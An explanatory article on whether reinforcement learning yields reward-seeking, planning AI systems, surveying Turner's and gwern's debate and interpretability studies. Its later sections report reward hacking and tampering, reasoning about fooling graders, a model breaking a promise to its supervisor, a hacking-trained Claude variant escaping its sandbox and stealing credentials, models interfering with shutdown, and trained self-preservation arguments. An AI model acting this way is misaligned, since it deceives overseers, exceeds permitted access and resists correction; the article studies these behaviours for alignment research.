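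The example shows that an algorithm that merely reinforces past actions can still produce policies that pursue reward. gwern again cited evolution, which produced people who plan several moves ahead at Go. Turner had used evolution to argue that selection for something doesn't create a desire for it. Both are right, since evolution produced planners, but most of them don't plan to spread their genes as widely as possible.

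It is less clear that the recurrent network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. His test needs a task that can be separated from the reward, and here the whole task is to pull the arm that gives reward. A line of code could also replace the network, as gwern noted, by repeating the last choice while recent rewards are high and switching when they fall, and few people would say that this code wants anything.

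The three phrases that the former Berkeley researcher found easy to confuse have different meanings. A policy is *optimized for* reward if training used reward to shape it. It is *optimizing for* reward if it chooses actions by how much reward they will bring. It is *optimal for* reward if no other policy would earn more. gwern's networks show how these come apart:

| Policy | Optimized for reward | Optimal for reward | Optimizing for reward |
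|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, before the swap | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plain network, after the swap | Yes | No | No |
| Recurrent network, after the swap | Yes | Nearly, since it needs a few pulls to detect the swap | Arguably |

Turner also warned against the opposite mistake of concluding that, because policy gradients only make rewarded actions more likely, they could never produce a system that optimizes for anything.

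Experts share the confusion. Turner reports challenging Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio over a talk that presented RL as producing reward maximizers. A reader suggested that Bengio had meant only that training searches for a high-reward policy. Turner answered that Bengio had been describing how trained policies would behave in unfamiliar situations, which is a claim about what they are optimizing for.

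### What does AlphaZero pursue?

gwern considered AlphaZero, the game-playing program from the previous section, an obvious case of a system that optimizes for reward, and accused Turner of relegating it to a footnote. Turner denied that it was one. Because the search looks for positions that the network rates highly, he argued, the complete system pursues whatever those estimates track, which could be winning, capturing pieces or "something stranger". He would agree with gwern if most of the work came from searching on the reward signal directly.

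gwern replied that the estimates are only a shortcut. As the search goes deeper it reaches positions where the game is over and the true result is known, and these results override any errors in the estimates. With unlimited time, the search would play perfectly whatever the network had learned. gwern also pointed to the behaviour of programs with this kind of search, which give up pieces or territory when ahead to make a narrow victory safer. A program that had come to value captured pieces wouldn't do that, but it makes sense for one that scores a win as 1 and a loss as 0 and ignores the margin.

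gwern has the better of the argument about captured pieces. A real game allows only limited search, however, so the estimates still matter, as Turner said. The two also meant different things by "reward". In AlphaZero's search, reward *is* winning the game, and the program has no move that would change its score without changing the result on the board. It can't face the choice between reward and task that defines Turner's reward optimizer. AlphaZero shows that an RL system can effectively pursue the goal its designers scored, which leaves open whether a system in a richer environment would pursue the score itself.

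### Turner's reassessment

By 2025 language models were often cheating on their tasks, and people asked Turner whether this refuted his view. In December he answered that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In *specification gaming*, a system scores well through an unintended solution, such as hardcoding the answers to a program's tests. In *reward optimization*, it seeks a high score for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that computes the score, which researchers call *reward tampering*. Turner considered nearly all the observed cases to be specification gaming, which his 2022 essay had made no prediction about. He admitted that he had nearly conceded that he was wrong before remembering what he had claimed.

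Turner supported his original prediction with *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude in stages to modify its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Low rates like this are evidence against the idea that RL systems tamper with their reward whenever they can. But tampering is only the most blatant form of reward optimization, and Turner acknowledged that nobody had a reliable test for the other forms, because different motives can lead to the same action.

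Turner withdrew an earlier argument that a desire for reward could become dominant only if it formed early in training, when a system doesn't yet know that reward exists. This may be true of infants and of robots that start from nothing, but a language model has read about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before RL begins. RL updates can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the first step.

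This is one reason Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. He also thinks that developers could easily make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to. And he worries that a model which has read that clever AIs always chase reward may come to see itself as a clever AI and act accordingly. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that training on documents which merely discuss Claude's tendency to hack can raise or lower how much it hacks, which gives this last worry some support.

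Turner still predicts that ordinary RL will not turn a system into a reward optimizer spontaneously, and he has stated what would prove him wrong. A published result must show an RL-trained system that meets three conditions:

1. Given a clear choice, it prefers more reward without the task to the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and in varied settings.
2. The preference came from standard RL training, without instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so.
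3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering with it or by deceiving whatever assigns it.

A second prediction, about the cause of the behaviour, would be wrong only if such a system appeared and researchers showed that its behaviour didn't depend on what it had read about misbehaving AIs.

### Reward-seeking in language models

Specification gaming remains the usual form of reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, September 2026) describes AI agents that hardcode solutions to automated tests or exploit the tests themselves, and that reason explicitly about fooling the grader. Reasoning about fooling the grader is close to Turner's third condition, because the grader assigns the reward. The boundary between gaming a specification and deceiving the reward process is therefore less sharp than his two categories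 suggest.

Models have also begun to reason more about who or what is scoring them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied this in OpenAI's o3 and newer models in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. The post on OpenAI's site reports that such reasoning increased during RL aimed at improving capabilities, both in games and in tests of ability and alignment. This reasoning is hard to interpret. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may want reward, want something that reward would help it get, be repeating what it has read about AIs, or simply mean "to do well". *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes o3 speculating at such length about what its developers wanted it to think that its reasoning could support nearly any interpretation. Such reasoning is rare in ordinary use. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya's study checked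 recent traffic, it confirmed the reasoning in about 0.01% of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns, though these figures may be undercounts.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided relying on what a model writes. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) and OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on texts in which these preferences were reversed. They then asked both copies to write code and measured the "grader gap", which is how much more often the first copy used comprehensions. If the first copy used them in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model with a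 fixed preference for comprehensions would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

They applied this to successive versions of o3 from an RL run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew over the run, while gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the leadership, stayed near zero. The effect extended to honesty. In one test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found it couldn't finish the task without the tool. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, reports that a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had read that the grader rewards honesty.

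This is much better evidence than a model's stated reasoning, because the researchers changed the belief and saw the behaviour change with it. They also checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack, the gap was 86 points, against 33 in the original. But Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even if the model only uses reward to get something else, while Turner's 2022 claim was about models valuing reward in itself.

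In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) created Hacker-Opus by training an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with large-scale RL on 80 environments they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. The version they started from never made such unauthorized attacks. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. It appeared aligned where there was no clear grader, and the researchers found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current task.

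Neither experiment has been shown to meet all of Turner's conditions:

| Condition | o3 without safety training | Hacker-Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers reward to the task in over 70% of varied choices | Not tested in this form | The announcement gives no such rate |
| Arose from standard RL | Yes, though later training supplied the beliefs about the grader | Arguably, since the researchers chose hackable environments |
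| Tries to influence the reward signal | Not tested | Yes |

Hacker-Opus comes closest. Whether it meets the second condition is debatable, because Anthropic normally works to remove hackable environments, but the researchers consider the run a plausible picture of training without those precautions. The o3 study contains one striking instance of the choice in the first condition. A user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered "4". One answer doesn't establish a rate across varied settings, but it shows that the choice Turner described has occurred in practice. His second prediction is further from being tested, since both models were presumably trained on a lot of text about AIs that chase reward.

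Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* proposes an experiment directly relevant to the first condition. In an "honest test", developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training in an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. But the model may not believe them. Redwood Research also describes an "influence-seeker", which Turner's conditions would not cover. Such a system wants to remain in use and will give up reward to do so. Developers might create one by accident if they repeatedly train away the reward-seekers they catch.

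## Does reinforcement learning produce policies that plan and pursue goals?

RL can produce a policy that plans, and researchers have found plans inside a small puzzle-solving network. It is much less clear whether RL does this more than other training methods, especially in language models, because researchers have rarely compared methods at equal levels of ability.

Turner listed five considerations in favour of the idea that RL encourages agentic cognition:

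| Consideration | Turner's judgement in 2023 |
|---|---|
| People use RL for video games and robotics, which seem to call for autonomous action | Not strong evidence |
| RL can reinforce behaviour that nobody can demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip | Not strong evidence |
| In many RL algorithms, the policy's current behaviour affects the data it learns from next | Not strong evidence, and his thoughts on it were still vague |
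| A 2022 study reported that RLHF increases power-seeking | Possibly persuasive, but he had only skimmed it |
| Humans and other animals seem to learn partly by something like RL, and some humans are agentic | Some evidence |

Turner leaned towards thinking that RL ties pretrained abilities together into goal pursuit, but he did not think RL was much more dangerous than other ways of computing parameter updates.

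### What might make the difference

Turner had asked for a mechanism, and one commenter proposed sparse reward. Next-token prediction scores a model's output at every token, whereas RL may give a single score for a whole program or game. Many different internal procedures could produce that score, so training constrains the policy's internals less. To get any reward at all, the policy must also learn steps that are rewarded only later, which makes lasting internal goals more useful. In next-token prediction, a goal that influences the output where it doesn't help prediction raises the error, and training corrects it. The commenter did not think this difference was fundamental to RL.

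Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suggest a related mechanism. Suppose a model is about to call someone "an accountant" but writes "a". During pretraining, this mistake affects little beyond that one token, because the algorithm supplies the correct "an" before the model predicts the next word. A model that learns from its own outputs has to continue from its mistake, so it may face more pressure to plan. This makes Turner's third consideration more concrete, but it is a hypothesis that Hanna and Ameisen did not test.

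Another commenter doubted that RL was special, because developers can get similar results with direct preference optimization (DPO), which people don't usually class as RL. RLHF typically maximizes reward minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the original model. The ideal policy for this objective gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

*p*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β),

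where *p*₀ is the original model's probability and *r* is the reward. If two answers start out equally likely, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5, the better answer ends up with a probability of 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or 0.88. DPO has the same ideal policy but gets there by adjusting the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without computing a reward or generating anything during training. The commenter would therefore be surprised if it shaped agency differently.

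A reply argued that DPO should count as RL if developers repeatedly collect preferences on the model's own new answers. This criterion is better than going by the method's name because it identifies a feature that could affect planning. However, the commenter's inference is weaker than it looks, because two networks can output the same probabilities through different computations, and real training stops well short of the ideal.

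A third argument is that agency arises before RL begins. People plan, bargain and deceive in the text they write, so a model that learns to predict this text learns to imitate agents. gwern relied mainly on this argument to answer Turner's question about why PPO should produce agency when prediction doesn't. In gwern's view, the two methods differ little, and agency comes from data that agents produced, combined with enough parameters and computing power. It disappears if any of these is too scarce. A tiny model might learn only to output the letter "e", and a large one trained on random letter sequences would learn only their statistics.

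gwern's answer explains how a model could acquire the ability to plan without RL. It says less about which goals the model will pursue, since a model that can write convincing dialogue for both a miser and a spendthrift needn't share the aims of either. RL might still make one pattern dominant, which is roughly what Turner meant by tying abilities together.

Some recent evidence fits that picture. A policy gradient can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already sometimes produces, so its results depend heavily on earlier training. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), two versions of the open model Qwen2-7B learned a target behaviour almost perfectly through RL, while a third, given different supervised fine-tuning beforehand, failed completely. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that RL left most of a model's internal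 features intact, whereas supervised fine-tuning created many new ones. But these experiments tested target outputs and reasoning problems, and a policy could reuse old features without acquiring a goal.

### The maze network

Lauro Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train a network of 3.5 million parameters to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 area. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a project that Turner supervised, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues then studied what the network did when the cheese was elsewhere.

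The policy sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and headed for the corner. The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes split. Using three distances in each maze, they correctly predicted whether the policy would reach the cheese 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps. That is odd for a planner, whose choice should depend on the length of the route, but it makes sense if seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit.

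They also examined a layer of the network with 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of values. Eleven of the channels appeared to track the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' values with values from another maze. The policy's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. They could also redirect the policy by setting one of the layer's 32,768 values to 5.5, after which it often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

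This control was only partial. The researchers measured it by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the path to a target. Three moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, for example, would score 0.71. In 13×13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

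Turner's test for an agent is whether it searches towards an internally represented goal, and the maze network only partly meets it. The network represents a location that steers its behaviour, but the study did not show that it looks ahead or compares routes. Any policy that can reach cheese must represent where the cheese is, so these channels could be described as perception as easily as motivation. The reason to call them goals is that changing them redirects the policy. "Policy" is still the safer word for this network, because what it pursues changes with context, much as shard theory describes.

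### The Sokoban network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network played on an 8×8 board with four boxes and had no built-in model of the game or search procedure. The researchers would count it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

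They first trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict two things from the network's internal values for each square: whether and from which direction the player would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network was representing its own future moves.

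The decoded moves formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at once. In some examples it first planned an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more rounds of computation.

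The researchers then tested whether the plans caused the moves. They built levels with a short and a long solution and edited the network's values to represent the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels that the policy then solved the long way, with the result for random edits of similar size in brackets.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the player the long way round | 94.6 (33.7) | 90.1 (29.8) | 98.8 (27.8) |
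| Push a box the long way round | 56.2 (31.5) | 72.7 (30.9) | 80.6 (4.1) |

The plan representations also emerged at about the same point in training as the ability to solve more levels with extra time to compute.

This network comes close to Turner's own example of an agentic policy, and it provides the "specific reason" he wanted people to have before calling a policy an agent. The evidence that it evaluates plans comes mostly from individual examples, and Bush and colleagues did not isolate a representation of the final goal. Even so, calling the network an agent is now based on a finding about how it works. The network also supports the point that gwern made with the two-armed bandit.

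The result may not extend to every network. This one performs several rounds of computation before each move, and its memory has the same grid layout as the board, which probably makes planning easier to learn. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but left open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment. They didn't train the same network to copy an expert's moves, so we don't know whether RL was necessary.

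### Planning inside language models

Language models can write out a plan before acting on it. It is harder to tell whether they also plan without writing anything down. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as doing so only if it has an internal representation of a later word that both causes it to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it.

They tested five open Qwen-3 models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest always chose "a", while the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. They also found features in the models for words like "accountant" that were active before the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold made it much more likely, even in mid-sized models that had failed.

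The models planned less when they had to complete rhyming couplets. Editing the features for the rhyme made the larger models end the line with a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Anthropic researchers had earlier found longer-range planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" in advance and wrote the next line to end with it. So planning occurs in language models, and in the Qwen-3 family it grows with size, as gwern's account would predict.

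Hanna and Ameisen insist on interventions because information in a network may have no effect on what the network does. They trained probes to predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story, and for some models the probes worked fairly well. But when they copied the model's internal values from one prompt into another, the second story introduced the first story's animal in fewer than 10% of cases. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also distinguishes information that a probe can detect from a plan that the model uses.

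In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b navigate grid mazes. They could decode a rough map of the maze and part of the model's route from its internal values. They predicted its next move correctly 66.5% of the time after it had reasoned, compared with 25% for guessing, and its next five moves 7.3% of the time before it had reasoned, compared with 0.1% for guessing. On average, 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate, which suggests that many errors came from a poor map, although some of those moves would have fitted the map by chance. Editing single layers did not change the model's behaviour, so the evidence that it uses these maps and plans is weaker than in the Sokoban study.

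The model was also less focused on its goal than one would expect from its success rate. It always fetched a key when a locked door blocked its way, but when there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, perhaps because keys usually matter in the games described in its training data.

### Ability and goal-directedness

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't fully try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a measure that separates the two:

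goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) ÷ (*R*\* − *R*₀).

*R* is the model's actual result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*\* is what the model could achieve if it fully used its abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights it can measure only imprecisely. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's skill at measuring would allow 18 cm, and it builds a tower of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or 0.67. A model that is worse at measuring could build a shorter tower and still score 1 if it fully used its abilities.

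The researchers estimated *R*\* by testing each skill separately. Most of the models they tested in early 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. Models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a stable property of the models.

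But Everitt and colleagues measured only how fully a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Likewise, an AI agent that finishes a day's worth of programming is pursuing a goal its user assigned. To learn whether its network has goals of its own, researchers would need to see what it pursues when the instructions change or run out.

### Comparing training methods

The commenter who had raised AlphaZero pointed out that it is difficult to test fairly whether RL is more dangerous than self-supervised training. The two would have to be compared at equal capability, but changing the training method also changes capability.

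The 2022 study on Turner's list, by Ethan Perez and colleagues, gave models questionnaires written by other models. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), larger models expressed a stronger preference for preserving their goals, and models with more RLHF training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it asked much older models what they would prefer. Later experiments gave models tools and an actual shutdown mechanism, and some models interfered with the mechanism to finish a task. These experiments are better evidence about behaviour, but they don't isolate the effect of RL.

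*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on 76 scenarios at successive stages of its training. In one scenario, the model manages a project, a team member falls ill, and the boss may replace the model if he learns of the delay. Another language model judged whether each answer showed "instrumental" behaviour, such as deception or self-preservation in the service of the assigned goal.

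| Stage of training | Instrumental answers |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
| After DPO | 38.2% |
| RL, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RL, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of RL | 11.8% |

The RL stage rewarded correct answers to problems that a program could check. The rate ended below where it began, but it should have kept rising if RL steadily made models more inclined to seek power or protect themselves. In a larger model from the same family, the rate also fell, from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end of RL.

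The decline is probably real on this test. Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of RL, 13 answers stopped being instrumental and 3 became so, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The rise after DPO is less certain. There, 18 answers became instrumental and 8 stopped being so, which would happen by chance about 8% of the time. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. The researchers cut off answers at 1,024 tokens, so if RL made the model reason at greater length, some later answers may have ended before any instrumental reasoning appeared. The model could also express fewer instrumental thoughts but still have the corresponding goals.

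Supervised fine-tuning can also produce this kind of behaviour without RL. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained a model on examples that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. When a user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, the model argued for keeping itself available during a software migration. The researchers had chosen the examples to produce such behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often it arises by accident.

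RL has a clearer advantage in planning as a skill. *CARL* (2026) reports that RL improved language models' scores on planning tests more than supervised fine-tuning did, partly because the supervised data often gave only one final answer, without reasoning, even when several plans would have worked. Hanna and Ameisen found more mixed results when they compared Qwen-3 models before and after instruction tuning. After tuning, the models were slightly worse at choosing "an" but much better at a task involving arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasizes.

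| Study | What it compares | Does it hold capability fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Alparslan and colleagues | Training stages of one model family | No |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Models before and after instruction tuning | No |
| *CARL* | RL and supervised fine-tuning | No, capability is what it measures |
| Everitt and colleagues | Models from three companies | Approximately, but it doesn't compare training methods |

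A more informative experiment would start with two copies of one pretrained model and train one with RL and the other with supervised fine-tuning until they performed equally well. It would then apply Everitt and colleagues' measure to both and test what each copy pursues without instructions. The easiest way to match their abilities would be to train the second copy on the first one's successful outputs. But if gwern is right that models absorb agency from data that agents produced, the second copy might acquire the first one's goals as well as its skills.
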